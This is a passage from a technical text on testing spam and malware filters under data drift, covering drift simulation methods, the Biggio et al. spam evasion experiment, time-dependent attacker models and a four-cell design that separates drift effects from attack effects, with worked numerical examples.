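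Another difficulty with the archive is that it is often hard to tell when and why real data changed. Lindstrom, Delany and Mac Namee point out in *AUTOPILOT* that this makes it hard to judge how well a classifier handled the drift. They therefore recorded real behaviour while changing the conditions themselves. A person drove a car in a computer game, and a classifier learned to predict the driver's actions from the car's position and speed. After two laps, they made the car lighter and quicker to accelerate. The share of recorded moments in which the driver was only accelerating fell from 90% to 6%, and a classifier trained on the first lap became almost useless. A tester could do something similar with email by subscribing a volunteer's mailbox to ten newsletters on a chosen date. The messages would be real, and the tester would know what had changed and when.

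Testers can also edit the archive's timeline. Garcia, Koerich and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for Generating Drift in Text Streams*, removed randomly chosen years from dated collections of reviews, so that the text jumped from one period to a later one. Every remaining review was genuine and in its original order. Rearranging whole periods is harder to defend, because replies in a mailbox could then arrive before the messages they answer. The literature review *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (2023) calls such tests unrealistic.

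### Mixing fixed sources

Biggio and colleagues cite a model of changing data from Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva's *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* (2007). The model treats the data at any moment as a mixture of K sources. Source i has fixed class proportions, P_i(Y), and a fixed distribution of features within each class, p_i(X|Y). Only the mixing proportion v_i(t), the share of the data that comes from source i at time t, changes over time. The tester can therefore specify the whole course of the drift as a table with one row for each time step and one column for each source, where each row adds up to 1.

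The sampling algorithm produces one labelled sample at each time step t:

1. Draw a source k at random, with probabilities v_1(t), …, v_K(t).
2. Draw a sample and its class label from source k.
3. Add both to the data set and move to the next time step.

To simulate a month of mail, a tester can repeat the draws as often as needed with the same row of proportions.

In gradual change between two sources, v_1 falls from 1 to 0 while v_2 rises from 0 to 1. A third of the way through, the proportions are 0.67 and 0.33. The paper's example is a device that starts to malfunction, with a few readings coming from the faulty state at first and eventually all of them. In abrupt change, one source replaces another in a single step, as in STAGGER, a widely used artificial data set of objects with a size, a colour and a shape. The class to recognize is "small and red" for the first 40 objects, "green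 or circular" for the next 40, and "medium or large" for the last 40. In recurring change, the proportions repeat after a period T, so v_i(t + T) = v_i(t). For example, a source of Christmas mail could return every December.

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) describes two forms that slow change can take, gradual and incremental. In gradual drift, each message comes from either the old source or the new one, and only the probability of each source changes, as when newsletters slowly replace a user's personal mail. In incremental drift, there are many sources, each slightly different from the one before, as when a person's vocabulary shifts over several years. Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva's framework can also represent incremental drift, by giving each time step its own source with a proportion of 1. But 1,000 time steps may then need 1,000 sources, and the tester must still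 specify how each source follows from the last.

### Newsletters as a worked example

Suppose that legitimate mail has two sources, personal mail and newsletters, and that the word "unsubscribe" occurs in 5% of personal mail and 80% of newsletters. If newsletters make up a share q of legitimate mail, the word occurs in this share of it:

0.05 (1 − q) + 0.80 q

As q rises from 20% to 50%, the word's frequency in legitimate mail rises from 20% to 42.5%, although neither personal mail nor newsletters have changed. The word therefore becomes weaker evidence of spam. If it occurs in 60% of spam, and spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the proportion of messages containing it that are spam falls from 75% to about 59%. A filter trained at the start would give the word too much weight, and most of the resulting false positives would be newsletters.

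This calculation is simple because both sources contain only legitimate mail. Mistakes are easier to make when the sources are whole streams that include spam, because a stream's share of the mixture may differ from its share of the legitimate mail. Suppose that 90% of one stream and 30% of another are legitimate, and that the tester mixes them in equal parts. Legitimate mail from the first stream then makes up 0.5 × 90% = 45% of all messages, and legitimate mail from the second makes up 0.5 × 30% = 15%. The first stream therefore supplies 45/60 = 75% of the legitimate mail. If "unsubscribe" occurs in 5% of the first stream's legitimate mail and 80% of the second's, it occurs in 23.75% of the mixture's legitimate mail. Averaging the two figures equally would wrongly give 42.5%.

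In general, the distribution of legitimate mail in a mixture of streams is

p(X|L, t) = Σ v_i(t) P_i(L) p_i(X|L) / Σ v_i(t) P_i(L), summed over the sources i

The factor P_i(L), the share of stream i that is legitimate, can be omitted only if it is the same for every stream. Weighting each p_i(X|L) by v_i(t) alone gives the wrong answer in the example above. Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva's sampling algorithm avoids this problem because each message comes with its label. The mistake would not show up in their two benchmark examples, STAGGER and a rotating class boundary, because only one source is active at a time. The mistake matters to a tester who calculates each class's distribution from a formula, or who reads v_i(t) as a share of legitimate mail.

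To make each stream supply half of the legitimate mail, the tester would have to take 25% of all messages from the first stream and 75% from the second. But this also lowers the overall share of legitimate mail from 60% to 45%. It is cleaner to choose the proportion of spam first and then mix the sources of legitimate mail and the sources of spam separately. Biggio and colleagues draw a sample in the same order, with the class before the features.

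### Smooth transitions and mixing tables

The proportions need not change in a straight line. *Tutorial 5* (Gomes and Bifet, 2017) shows how MOA, a software package for experiments on data streams, moves from one stream to another. The probability that a sample comes from the new stream follows a sigmoid curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The user sets the centre and width of the transition, both counted in samples. In one example, the transition is centred on the 50,000th of 100,000 samples and is 20,000 samples wide. A width of 1 makes the change abrupt, and placing one transition inside another produces several changes in a row.

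A common formula for such a curve is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − p)/w))

With this formula, the new stream supplies about 12% of the samples at the start of the transition window, 50% at its centre and 88% at its end. If the share of newsletters is q(t) = 0.2 + 0.3 s(t), the frequency of "unsubscribe" in legitimate mail rises from 22.7% to 39.8% within the window, and the rest of the change happens outside it. A tester who needs stable periods before and after the change should therefore leave a wide margin on both sides of the window.

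Costa, Silva and colleagues, in *DOTS*, present a tool that mixes real texts. The user supplies a file of documents for each class and a table giving the number of documents from each class in each time window. For email, a tester could treat personal mail, newsletters and spam as three classes and label the first two as legitimate afterwards:

| Month | Personal mail | Newsletters | Spam | Legitimate mail with "unsubscribe" |
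|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 320 | 80 | 600 | 20% |
| April | 260 | 140 | 600 | 31.25% |
| July | 200 | 200 | 600 | 42.5% |

The table gives a count for each kind of mail, so the weighting mistake cannot arise, and spam stays at 60% of the total.

Costa and colleagues tried the tool on Twitter posts, with a classifier that predicted a post's hashtag. The F1 score was 79% for a hashtag with sudden drift and 58% for one with gradual drift. Each pattern had a different hashtag, and some hashtags may be easier to predict, so these scores do not show that gradual drift is harder to handle. To compare patterns of drift, a tester should apply several tables to the same messages.

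Mixing also makes some mistakes easy. If the training and test mail come from the same file, the same message can land in both, so the tester should divide each file before drawing from it. If the personal mail is from 2022 and the newsletters are from 2025, temporal cues will reveal which source a message came from. The sources also stay fixed, so July's newsletters are no different from January's. Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva acknowledge the more basic problem that there are infinitely many changes to simulate and it is difficult to define which are realistic. A tester can model a rise in newsletters to 25% or to 50%, but the model gives no basis for expecting either.

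### Moving parameters along a trend

A trend model changes the sources themselves in small steps. The standard artificial example is the moving hyperplane, in which a flat boundary separates two classes and gradually turns. In MOA's version, the weights that define the boundary change slightly after each sample. The user sets the size of this change and the probability that its direction reverses.

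A tester could fit a trend to the frequency of each word in legitimate mail. If "meeting" falls from 20% to 16% of legitimate mail in six months, a straight line reaches zero two years later and then becomes negative. The usual way to avoid this is to fit the line to the log-odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), where f is the word's frequency, which keeps the predicted frequency between 0 and 1. With this method, the predicted frequency is 12.7% a year after the first measurement and 10.0% after eighteen months.

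Unlike a mixture, a trend can go beyond anything in the archive, and the tester can make the change larger or smaller. *DenDrift* (2021), a paper on profiling computers on a network, includes a generator that lets the user choose the size of the drift. The generator produces candidate distributions until one is within a set tolerance of the requested Jensen-Shannon distance from the original. This distance is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. A tester could set it to the largest monthly change in the archive, although two changes of the same size can affect a filter very differently.

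Trend models are harder to use with text. Many classifiers represent text as embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from it, and Garcia and colleagues warn that changing individual numbers can produce a meaningless result. They also describe a method that replaces adjectives in the text with their opposites, so that "Good prices and friendly service" becomes "Bad prices and unfriendly service". This method can also choose unsuitable words, because the word database they used lists "evilness" as an opposite of "good".

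A bag-of-words model has a similar problem if each word follows its own trend. Suppose that "browser" and "unsubscribe" each appear in 5% of personal mail and 80% of newsletters, independently within each kind of mail. If half of the legitimate mail is newsletters, about 32% of legitimate messages contain both words. A model that draws each word separately, at its overall frequency of 42.5%, would put both in only 18% of messages. It would generate too few messages full of typical newsletter words, which may be the legitimate messages that the filter is most likely to misclassify.

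### Why steady decay is a poor assumption

A smooth trend can also suggest that a classifier gets steadily worse as its training data age. Bryl's mailbox did not behave like this, and neither did a much larger collection of Android apps. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, collected 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained six kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and tested them on later years. These are the average results for one of the detectors, LightGBM, using features that it can read without running the app:

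| Test years | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 91.6% | 98.4% |
| 2016–2017 | 40.3% | 82.3% |
| 2018–2025 | 35.7% | 84.0% |

Most of the loss came early. After that, F1 fell a little further while AUC rose slightly, and the same was true of the other five detectors with these features. The two measures may differ in direction partly because F1 depends on how common malware is. Malware made up 44% of the collected apps in 2016 but 1.4% in 2024, so F1 could fall even if the detector classified both malware and legitimate apps as accurately as before. The results also varied widely within each period. LightGBM's F1 had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points in 2016–2017 and 24 in the later years, so we can't infer a steady trend in either direction from the averages.

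The apps did become less like those of 2013 over time. For features describing which parts of a program call which others, the average difference from 2013 rose from almost zero to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Legitimate apps changed more than malware, especially in these features, probably because Android and its programming tools kept developing. Accuracy therefore need not fall steadily as the data move further from where they started. A tester should generate the mail for each month and run the filter on it, instead of measuring the loss over two months and assuming it continues at the same rate.

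### Forecasting future samples

The most ambitious approach is to learn how samples have changed and use this to generate future ones. Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024) tried this on Windows malware in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, in work done mainly in 2022. They used generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates artificial samples and becomes more realistic by training against a second that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Their version learned to turn the feature vectors of older malware into vectors resembling later malware. They trained it separately for successive periods, with each sample's malware family as an input. They then applied the learned changes to recent malware, added the results to the training data, and tested the detector on samples from the following period.

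The researchers compared a detector retrained only on recent data with one that also trained on generated samples of future malware, and with one that also trained on real samples from the test period. Training on real future samples is impossible in practice but shows how much a perfect forecast could help, which makes the comparison useful for any drift model. The researchers used 100 features and the 21 malware families whose data had changed most, and set thresholds for a false positive rate of 1%. On a public data set divided into months, the generated samples raised the detection rate by 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for the real future samples. On the antivirus company Avast's own data, divided into weeks, the average gains were 3.2 and 7 points, and the generated samples' best weekly gain was 13 points. On average, the forecasts achieved between a fifth and a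 half of the improvement that real future samples gave.

These results come from families chosen because they drifted. When the researchers looked at all families in the Avast data, even training on real future samples did only slightly better than regular retraining. In the last test week, the detector trained with GAN samples had three times the false positive rate of the ordinary one. Malware altered to evade the current detector poorly predicted the next period's malware. Adding it to the training data changed the detection rate by −0.6 points on the public data and +0.6 on Avast's.

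Bošanský and colleagues generated only malware, which is the main gap in their work for modelling legitimate mail. One reason they give for expecting predictable change is that a single author is trying to get past a detector, which is not the case for legitimate software or email. Another reason, inertia, could still apply, since a sender who has just started a weekly newsletter will probably send another next week. Later work has continued with methods that react to drift. The two adaptation methods that Kamol and colleagues test in 2026 respond to new samples after they appear and do not generate future ones.

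A tester today could ask a large language model to write next year's emails. The messages would probably look convincing, but their topics or proportions could still be wrong. Checking such a forecast against past mail is also difficult, because a model trained on text from 2025 may do well at "predicting" that year's mail by using information it already has.

### Checking a drift model on past months

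A tester can check any drift model by asking it to predict months that are already in the archive:

1. Choose a past month as the simulated present, and fit the model using only the mail and labels available by then.
2. Generate legitimate mail for a later month, as far ahead as the security test is meant to look.
3. Run the same fixed filter on the generated mail and on the real mail of that month, and compare the false positive rates.
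4. Train a classifier to tell the generated messages from the real ones, as in the comparison of two time windows.
5. Move the simulated present forward and repeat.

The same steps work for spam if the miss rate replaces the false positive rate, but old attacks in the archive make the result harder to interpret.

The results should be compared with two reference points. The first is the forecast that nothing will change. Žliobaitė notes that this is the most common assumption about future data in methods for handling drift, although researchers rarely state it. A model that cannot beat this forecast adds complexity without improving the prediction. The second is the difference between two random halves of the real month's mail. Even a perfect model could not be expected to do better, because the halves differ only by chance.

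For example, suppose a filter has a false positive rate of 0.10% in January, the drift model predicts 0.25% for December, and the measured December rate is 0.40%. The model's error is 0.15 percentage points, half the 0.30-point error of the no-change forecast. But if December had 5,000 legitimate messages, the measured rate is based on 20 false positives, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24% to 0.62%. The model's prediction is just inside this interval and the no-change forecast is well outside it. One such month is weak evidence in favour of the model, and the tester should check whether the result holds from other starting points.

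Long forecasts can be checked against archived mail only a few times. With three years of mail, at least one year for fitting and a forecast eleven months ahead, there are 14 possible starting points, and their data overlap heavily. The archive may also contain nothing like the next important change. A model fitted to mail from before 2024 could have passed every check and still failed to predict the effect of Gmail's authentication rules.

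A drift model that forecasts poorly can still be useful for what-if analysis. For example, a designer may want to know how the false positive rate would change if newsletters made up half of legitimate mail. A tester can estimate this using a mixture with that share of newsletters, without knowing how likely the change is. The tester should then report the assumed change alongside the result and not present the result as a forecast.

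## Defining an attack relative to changing data

A drift model gives the tester unmanipulated mail for each month. The tester also needs attack samples for each month, and therefore a rule for altering ordinary spam to evade the filter. Biggio and colleagues used such a rule in a spam experiment published in 2014, but the rule has no time index.

### The 2014 spam experiment

The mail came from the TREC 2007 corpus, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam messages. Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 in order of arrival, trained on the first 10,000 and tested on the next 10,000. The features recorded which words each message contained. From the words in the training mail, they kept the 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 most informative about a message's class. They trained eight filters, a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) for each of the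 four vocabularies. A linear SVM places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training samples.

The simulated attacker wanted as much spam as possible to pass as legitimate, and knew the classifier's vocabulary, every weight and the threshold. The attacker could alter every spam message in the test set, but no legitimate mail and no training data. In each message, the attacker could change up to n_max words by inserting absent words or obscuring present ones, for example by misspelling them.

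To measure detection, Biggio and colleagues used the part of the area under the ROC curve where the false positive rate (FP) is at most 10%:

AUC10% = ∫ TP(FP) dFP, from FP = 0 to FP = 0.1

Here TP(FP) is the share of spam that the filter catches when its threshold gives a false positive rate of FP. The measure's highest possible value is 0.1. A filter that catches 90% of the spam at every threshold in the range scores 0.09, and one that assigns scores at random gets 0.005. The measure ignores thresholds that would mark more than a tenth of the legitimate mail as spam.

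Without an attack, all eight filters performed about equally well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not help a designer choose between them. Under attack, they deteriorated at very different rates. The logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength. AUC10% reached zero at 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter. At that point, no altered spam message scored above the threshold at which the filter flags 10% of the legitimate mail, which is worse than random scoring.

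Biggio and colleagues treat the result at n_max = 0 as a classical evaluation, but that result, like every other point on the curve, already includes the effect of unmeasured drift between the training and test mail. That drift probably built up over a short time. Cormack and Lynam (2007) report in *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* that the 75,419 messages reached one server between April 8 and July 6, 2007. At a steady rate, 10,000 messages would cover about 12 days.

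Some evidence suggests that this drift was mild. In NIST's results for the same corpus, a University of Waterloo filter received correct labels for only the first 10,000 messages, yet its 1 − AUC was between 0.009% and 0.021% in four runs. However, these figures cover the whole corpus and a different filter, so they do not show how much drift affected the eight filters of 2014.

### Earlier work on word attacks

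Spammers were inserting and obscuring words long before 2014. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many words a spammer must insert to get half of the blocked spam past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (a form of logistic regression) on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. They set both thresholds for a false positive rate of 10%, which is high, partly because users had labelled some messages wrongly.

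Some of their simulated spammers had no access to the filter. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because a lot of spam already contained random words. Words that are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam worked better. Since spammers cannot easily obtain other people's mail, Lowd and Meek used substitutes, including Reuters news articles from 1987 and posts from 1992 on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. They compared these with spam from April 2004. With the most effective substitute for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

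A spammer who could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them needed far fewer words, 29 against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy. But finding those words took about 62,000 test messages for naive Bayes and about 69,000 for maximum entropy.

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter. But it was easier to evade with test messages because it gave some words very large weights. Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed a remedy in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) explain in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* that the idea is to spread the weights as evenly as possible, so that a spammer has to change more words. For example, if a message scores 3 and one innocent word has a weight of −3.5, inserting that word is enough to evade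 the filter. If no weight is larger than 0.1 in either direction, the spammer has to change at least 31 words.

One of Kolcz and Teo's methods trains many linear filters on random subsets of the words and averages their weights, which makes the weights more even. More even weights can make a filter more robust but less accurate on unaltered mail. They may also be why the logistic regression with 20,000 words held up best in Biggio and colleagues' 2014 study, but the study does not report its weights.

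### The best word changes against a known filter

For a spam message x, the attacker in the 2014 experiment looks for the altered message A(x) with the lowest score within the budget:

A(x) = the x′ that minimizes Σ wᵢx′ᵢ, subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max

The second sum counts the words that differ between the original and the altered message. Inserting word i adds its weight wᵢ to the score, which helps the spammer only if the weight is negative. Obscuring the word subtracts wᵢ, which helps only if the weight is positive. The most that changing word i can lower the score is therefore

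rᵢ(x) = max(0, −wᵢ) if the word is absent, or max(0, wᵢ) if it is present

In a linear filter these reductions add up, so the reduction from changing one word does not depend on whether the attacker changes others. The best attack is therefore to make the n_max changes with the largest rᵢ(x).

Suppose a filter has w₀ = 0 and these weights: "meeting" −2.0, "invoice" −1.5, "webinar" −0.2, "crypto" +0.8, "free" +1.2 and "pills" +2.5. The filter blocks any message that scores zero or more, and a spam message containing "free" and "pills" scores 3.7. If the spammer can change at most two words, the best attack is to obscure "pills" and insert "meeting", which lowers the score to −0.8.

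Now suppose the users' company replaces its meetings with webinars. The word "meeting" becomes rare in legitimate mail and "webinar" becomes common. If nobody retrains the filter, "meeting" still has a weight of −2.0, and the spammer's best two changes stay the same because the formula for rᵢ(x) contains only the filter's weights and the spam message. Drift in legitimate mail therefore cannot change the best attack on a fixed linear filter that the attacker knows fully. If the threshold is also fixed, the miss rate under that attack stays the same too, and the drift affects only the false positive rate.

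The attack on a linear classifier depends little on the sample, and Biggio and colleagues give an extreme example in their chapter on SVMs. Their features were counts of keywords in PDF files, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file. The attack added the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reached the limit of 100, then moved on to the next. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past the linear detector. When the features record only whether a word is present, the attack depends a little more on the message, because a spammer cannot insert a word that is already there.

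The best attack on a fixed nonlinear filter also depends only on the filter and the message, but it is harder to find. A search that lowers the score in small steps can get stuck before the file passes the filter. In the PDF experiment, a fully informed attacker evaded a nonlinear SVM more often when the search also favoured files resembling known legitimate ones. Legitimate data can therefore affect the attack by guiding the search, even when the attacker already knows the filter.

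### How changes in the mail affect the attack

Legitimate drift affects an attack most simply when it leads the operator to reset the threshold. Suppose new newsletters get high scores, and the operator raises the threshold from 0 to 1 so that the filter stops blocking them. In the example, a spam message with "free" and "crypto" scores 2.0, and inserting "meeting" lowers its score to exactly 0. The filter would have blocked the modified message at the old threshold but lets it through at the new one. The best word to insert is still the same, but the spammer now needs one change instead of two.

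The choice of performance measure can have the same effect. AUC10% compares filters at given false positive rates, so the legitimate mail in the test set determines the thresholds. If that mail starts to score higher, AUC10% can fall even though every spam message, altered or not, keeps its old score. To show how an unadjusted filter performs, a tester should also report the miss rate at the original threshold.

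Retraining has a larger effect because it changes the weights. A filter trained on the company's newer mail would treat "webinar" as a sign of legitimate mail and rely less on "meeting", so the spammer would do better to insert "webinar".

Legitimate drift also matters when the attacker does not know the weights. Such an attacker can train a substitute filter on other mail or imitate legitimate messages directly. In the PDF experiment, a substitute trained on only 100 files was nearly as useful to the attacker as full knowledge of the detector. An attacker who trains a substitute on current legitimate mail will choose different words as that mail changes. But using newer mail can weaken the attack if the filter still has its old weights. In the example, a spammer who copies today's mail might insert "webinar", which lowers the score by 0.2, while one who works from old mail might insert "meeting",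 which lowers it by 2.0.

The tester may also require the altered message to look plausible to its reader. Inserting "christmas" in July might get an advertisement past the filter but make the recipient suspicious. A simple rule would let the spammer insert only words that occur in at least 1% of the current month's legitimate mail. The permitted words would then change as that mail changed, even if the filter did not. The 2014 spam experiment had no such rule.

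Drift in unmanipulated spam affects the attack more directly because it changes the message the spammer starts with. If spammers stop selling pills and start promoting cryptocurrency, the best attack changes even though the filter has not, because the message no longer contains the word "pills" to obscure. The best two changes to a message with "free" and "crypto" are to insert "meeting" and "invoice", which lowers its score from 2.0 to −1.5.

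### The attack as a function of the baseline

These dependencies fit into one rule. Let t be the month in which the spammer sends the message and τ the date of the spammer's knowledge, which cannot be later than t. The altered message is

A(x; t, τ) = the x′ that minimizes ĝ(x′; τ), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ n_max and x′ ∈ C(t)

ĝ(x′; τ) is the score the attacker expects, based on what they knew at τ. This is the filter's real score at that date if the attacker is fully informed; otherwise, it may come from a substitute filter trained on the mail they had by then. d(x, x′) is the number of changed words, and C(t) is the set of messages allowed in month t, such as those that would look plausible.

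The tester applies this rule to every spam message in the month's baseline. The distribution of the attack samples is then

p(X = z | Y=M, A=T, t) = Σ p(X = x | Y=M, A=F, t), summed over every x that the rule turns into z

For example, suppose two feature vectors make up 3% and 2% of December's ordinary spam, and the attack turns both into the same vector. That vector then makes up 5% of the attack samples, provided no other message becomes identical to it. Multiplying each vector's share of the attack samples by the share of mail that is spam and the share of spam that the attacker manipulates gives p(X, Y=M, A=T, t), the attack distribution that Biggio and colleagues proposed defining as a function of the baseline.

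If the attacker manipulates all spam, as in the 2014 experiment, the test mail contains no unmanipulated spam. The spam part of p(X, Y, A=F, t) is then zero, and the rule has nothing to act on. The tester should therefore define the baseline as what spammers would have sent that month if they had not been trying to evade the filter.

### Frozen, lagging and current attackers

The date of the attacker's knowledge, τ, matters when the filter changes. A frozen attacker uses what they knew at the start of the test, so τ stays the same. A lagging attacker's knowledge is always out of date by a fixed amount, such as three months. A current attacker knows the filter as it is when they send the message at time t, so τ = t.

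Suppose the operator retrains the filter from the earlier example during the year, and its weights change as follows, with w₀ still at zero:

| Word | January | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | −2.0 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| invoice | −1.5 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| webinar | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| free | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| crypto | +0.8 | +1.3 | +1.6 |

In December, three spammers each want to send a message containing "free" and "crypto". The December filter gives it a score of 2.8. Each spammer has full knowledge of the filter at one date and may change two words:

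| Attacker | Weights known | Changes | Score in December | Words needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | January | Insert "meeting" and "invoice" | 1.4 | 4 |
| Lagging | September | Insert "invoice", obscure "crypto" | 0.2 | 3 |
| Current | December | Insert "webinar", obscure "crypto" | −0.6 | 2 |

Only the current attacker's message gets past the filter. The frozen attacker used half of the budget on "meeting", which now lowers the score by only 0.4. If the operator had kept the January filter, all three attackers would have known the same weights and made the same changes.

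For a given budget and set of allowed changes, a fully informed current attacker gets the lowest possible score for every message. Nobody with older knowledge can do better, so the current attacker is the right choice for a worst-case test. Testing with only a frozen attacker can make a regularly retrained filter look safer than it is. After Lowd and Meek added altered spam to the training data, their filters blocked about as much spam under attack as they had before it. But the experiment assumed that spammers would not find new words before the filter retrained.

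Old attacks do not always become less effective so quickly. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, reports that fixed attack policies with full knowledge of the detector had an average success rate of 99.9% over three years, and that retraining for drift reduced it only to 98.2%.

A realistic lag depends on how long the attacker needs to learn about a new filter. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, the most effective word list against naive Bayes took about 62,000 test messages to find. A spammer sending 5,000 a day would need more than 12 days, and would have to start again if the operator retrained the filter before then. A less effective list took about 3,100 messages, or less than a day, but the spammer had to insert 59 words instead of 29. Some malware developers can stay almost current, because they test their programs before releasing them. *Trident* (2026) cites a finding that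 they often submit early versions to public detection tools and revise them until no tool flags them.

An attacker's information may also come from different times. In Lowd and Meek's study, spammers without access to the filter combined spam from the previous month with 17-year-old news articles. A tester should therefore record the date of each thing the attacker knows: the filter's vocabulary, its weights, its threshold, and any samples of spam or legitimate mail.

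### Generating the test set for each month

The sampling algorithm of Biggio and colleagues needs only small changes to work with a baseline that varies over time. For each month t, the tester does the following:

1. Draw a class, legitimate or malicious, from that month's proportions, p(Y | t).
2. Draw the manipulation flag from p(A | Y, t). In an evasion test, it is always false for legitimate mail.
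3. Draw a message x of that class from the month's unmanipulated mail, with replacement.
4. If the flag is true, replace x with A(x; t, τ).
5. Add the result and its class to the test set. Record the month, the flag and the original message separately, where the filter cannot use them.
6. Repeat until the month has the required number of samples.

The original algorithm has no index t, and it can draw attack samples from a pool that the tester prepares in advance. Applying the attack after drawing the message makes the link to the month's baseline explicit. Keeping the original message also lets the tester calculate the attack success rate, which depends on whether the filter would have caught the unaltered version. To compare attackers or budgets, the tester should use the same drawn messages, so that chance differences between samples do not affect the comparison.

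For a given attacker and budget, the word attack always alters a message in the same way, so 500 spam messages can produce at most 500 different attack samples, no matter how many the tester draws.

Before running the test, the tester should fix the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and budget, as in the original framework, and add the date of the attacker's knowledge:

| Choice | In the 2014 spam experiment | In a test over time |
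|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lowest possible score for each spam message | The same goal every month |
| Knowledge | Vocabulary, weights and threshold | Also any samples of spam or legitimate mail |
| Date of knowledge | Not needed, as each filter was fixed | A date or a lag for each item |
| Capability | Any word in any test spam | Share of spam altered and words allowed each month |
| Budget | Increasing values of n_max | The same values every month |

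If the tester fixes these choices before seeing the results, they can't pick the lag or budget that makes a filter look best. The tester also needs to define the attacker's goal precisely. Some spammers might stop changing words as soon as the message passes, while the attacker in the 2014 experiment uses the whole budget to push the score as low as possible. In their SVM chapter, Biggio and colleagues prefer an attacker who uses the whole budget, because a slightly stricter threshold would stop messages that only just pass. If the tester instead chooses an attacker who stops early, the threshold affects both how many words the spammer changes and whether the message gets through.

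A constant budget can also let the attack alter a larger share of each message in some months than in others. Changing 30 words leaves most of a long advertisement intact but could replace nearly all of a short one. If the length of ordinary spam changes during the test, the tester should report both n_max and the average share of each message's words that the attack alters.

All of this models attacks as changes to feature vectors, which *How Robust is Robust ML?* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes as a simplification. The simplification matters more over time when spammers obscure words. In a feature vector, writing "che4p" for "cheap" only switches off the feature for "cheap". Once the operator retrains the filter on such messages, "che4p" may become a feature with a positive weight, and the same misspelling then removes one sign of spam and adds another. A tester who still treats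 it as a deletion would overestimate how well the misspelling works. The attack therefore has to specify which misspelling replaces each word, and the tester has to recompute the altered message's features whenever the filter's vocabulary changes.

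## Separating the effect of drift from the effect of an attack

A filter's miss rate on December's attacked mail combines the harm from the attack with the harm from changes in the mail since training. To separate the two, the tester also has to run the filter on December's mail without the attack, and on old mail with and without it. Comparing the four results shows the size of each effect and any extra harm that appears only when drift and attack occur together.

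### The four-cell design

The four miss rates fit in a small table:

| | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | m₀₀ | m₀₁ |
| New data | m₁₀ | m₁₁ |

The filter's weights and the attack budget stay the same in all four cells. The old data should come from about the same time as the training data, but the filter must not have trained on them. Otherwise, the usual drop in performance on mail the filter hasn't seen would look like drift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) takes the same precaution in its experiments. In archived mail, "without attack" can only mean without the simulated attack, because some of the spam may contain real manipulation that nobody has labelled.

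The tester can then calculate three quantities:

- drift effect = m₁₀ − m₀₀
- attack effect = m₀₁ − m₀₀
- interaction = m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀

The drift effect, the attack's effect on old mail and the interaction add up to m₁₁ − m₀₀, the total change from old mail without an attack to new mail with one. The interaction equals (m₁₁ − m₁₀) − (m₀₁ − m₀₀), the attack's effect on new mail minus its effect on old mail. If the interaction is positive, the attack does more damage after the drift than before it.

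The same definitions apply to the false positive rate. An attack that alters only spam cannot change how a filter with a fixed threshold treats legitimate mail, so for this rate the attack effect and the interaction are both zero.

### A worked example

Suppose that the scores of legitimate messages follow a normal distribution with mean 0, that spam scores follow one with mean 4, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. The filter blocks messages that score at or above its threshold. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33, because 1% of a standard normal distribution lies above that value. The miss rate is

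miss rate = Φ(threshold − mean spam score)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Without an attack, this is Φ(2.33 − 4) = 4.7%. An attack that lowers every spam score by 1 raises it to Φ(2.33 − 3) = 25.0%.

Legitimate scores then drift up by 0.5, perhaps because users have joined newsletters that look a little like advertising. Spam does not change. What happens next depends on whether the operator keeps the old threshold or raises it to 2.83, which brings the false positive rate back to 1%:

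| | False positive rate | Missed without attack | Missed with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 1% | 4.7% | 25.0% |
| New data, old threshold | 3.4% | 4.7% | 25.0% |
| New data, threshold reset | 1% | 12.0% | 43.1% |

With the old threshold, all the harm from drift appears as false positives, and drift does not interact with the attack. Resetting the threshold makes the harm appear as missed spam instead. Drift alone then raises the missed-spam rate from 4.7% to 12.0% (7.3 percentage points), the attack alone raises it to 25.0% (20.3 points), and the two together raise it to 43.1% (38.4 points). The interaction is therefore 38.4 − 7.3 − 20.3 = 10.8 points, even though drift did not change the spam.

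The interaction comes from the shape of the bell curve. At first, the threshold is 1.67 standard deviations below the mean spam score. Resetting it shortens that distance by 0.5 and the attack shortens it by 1, so together they shorten it by 1.5, with no interaction in distance. But few spam messages score far below the mean, so raising the threshold by 0.5 without the attack loses only 7.3% of the spam. The attack brings many more messages close to the threshold, so the same move loses 18.1%.

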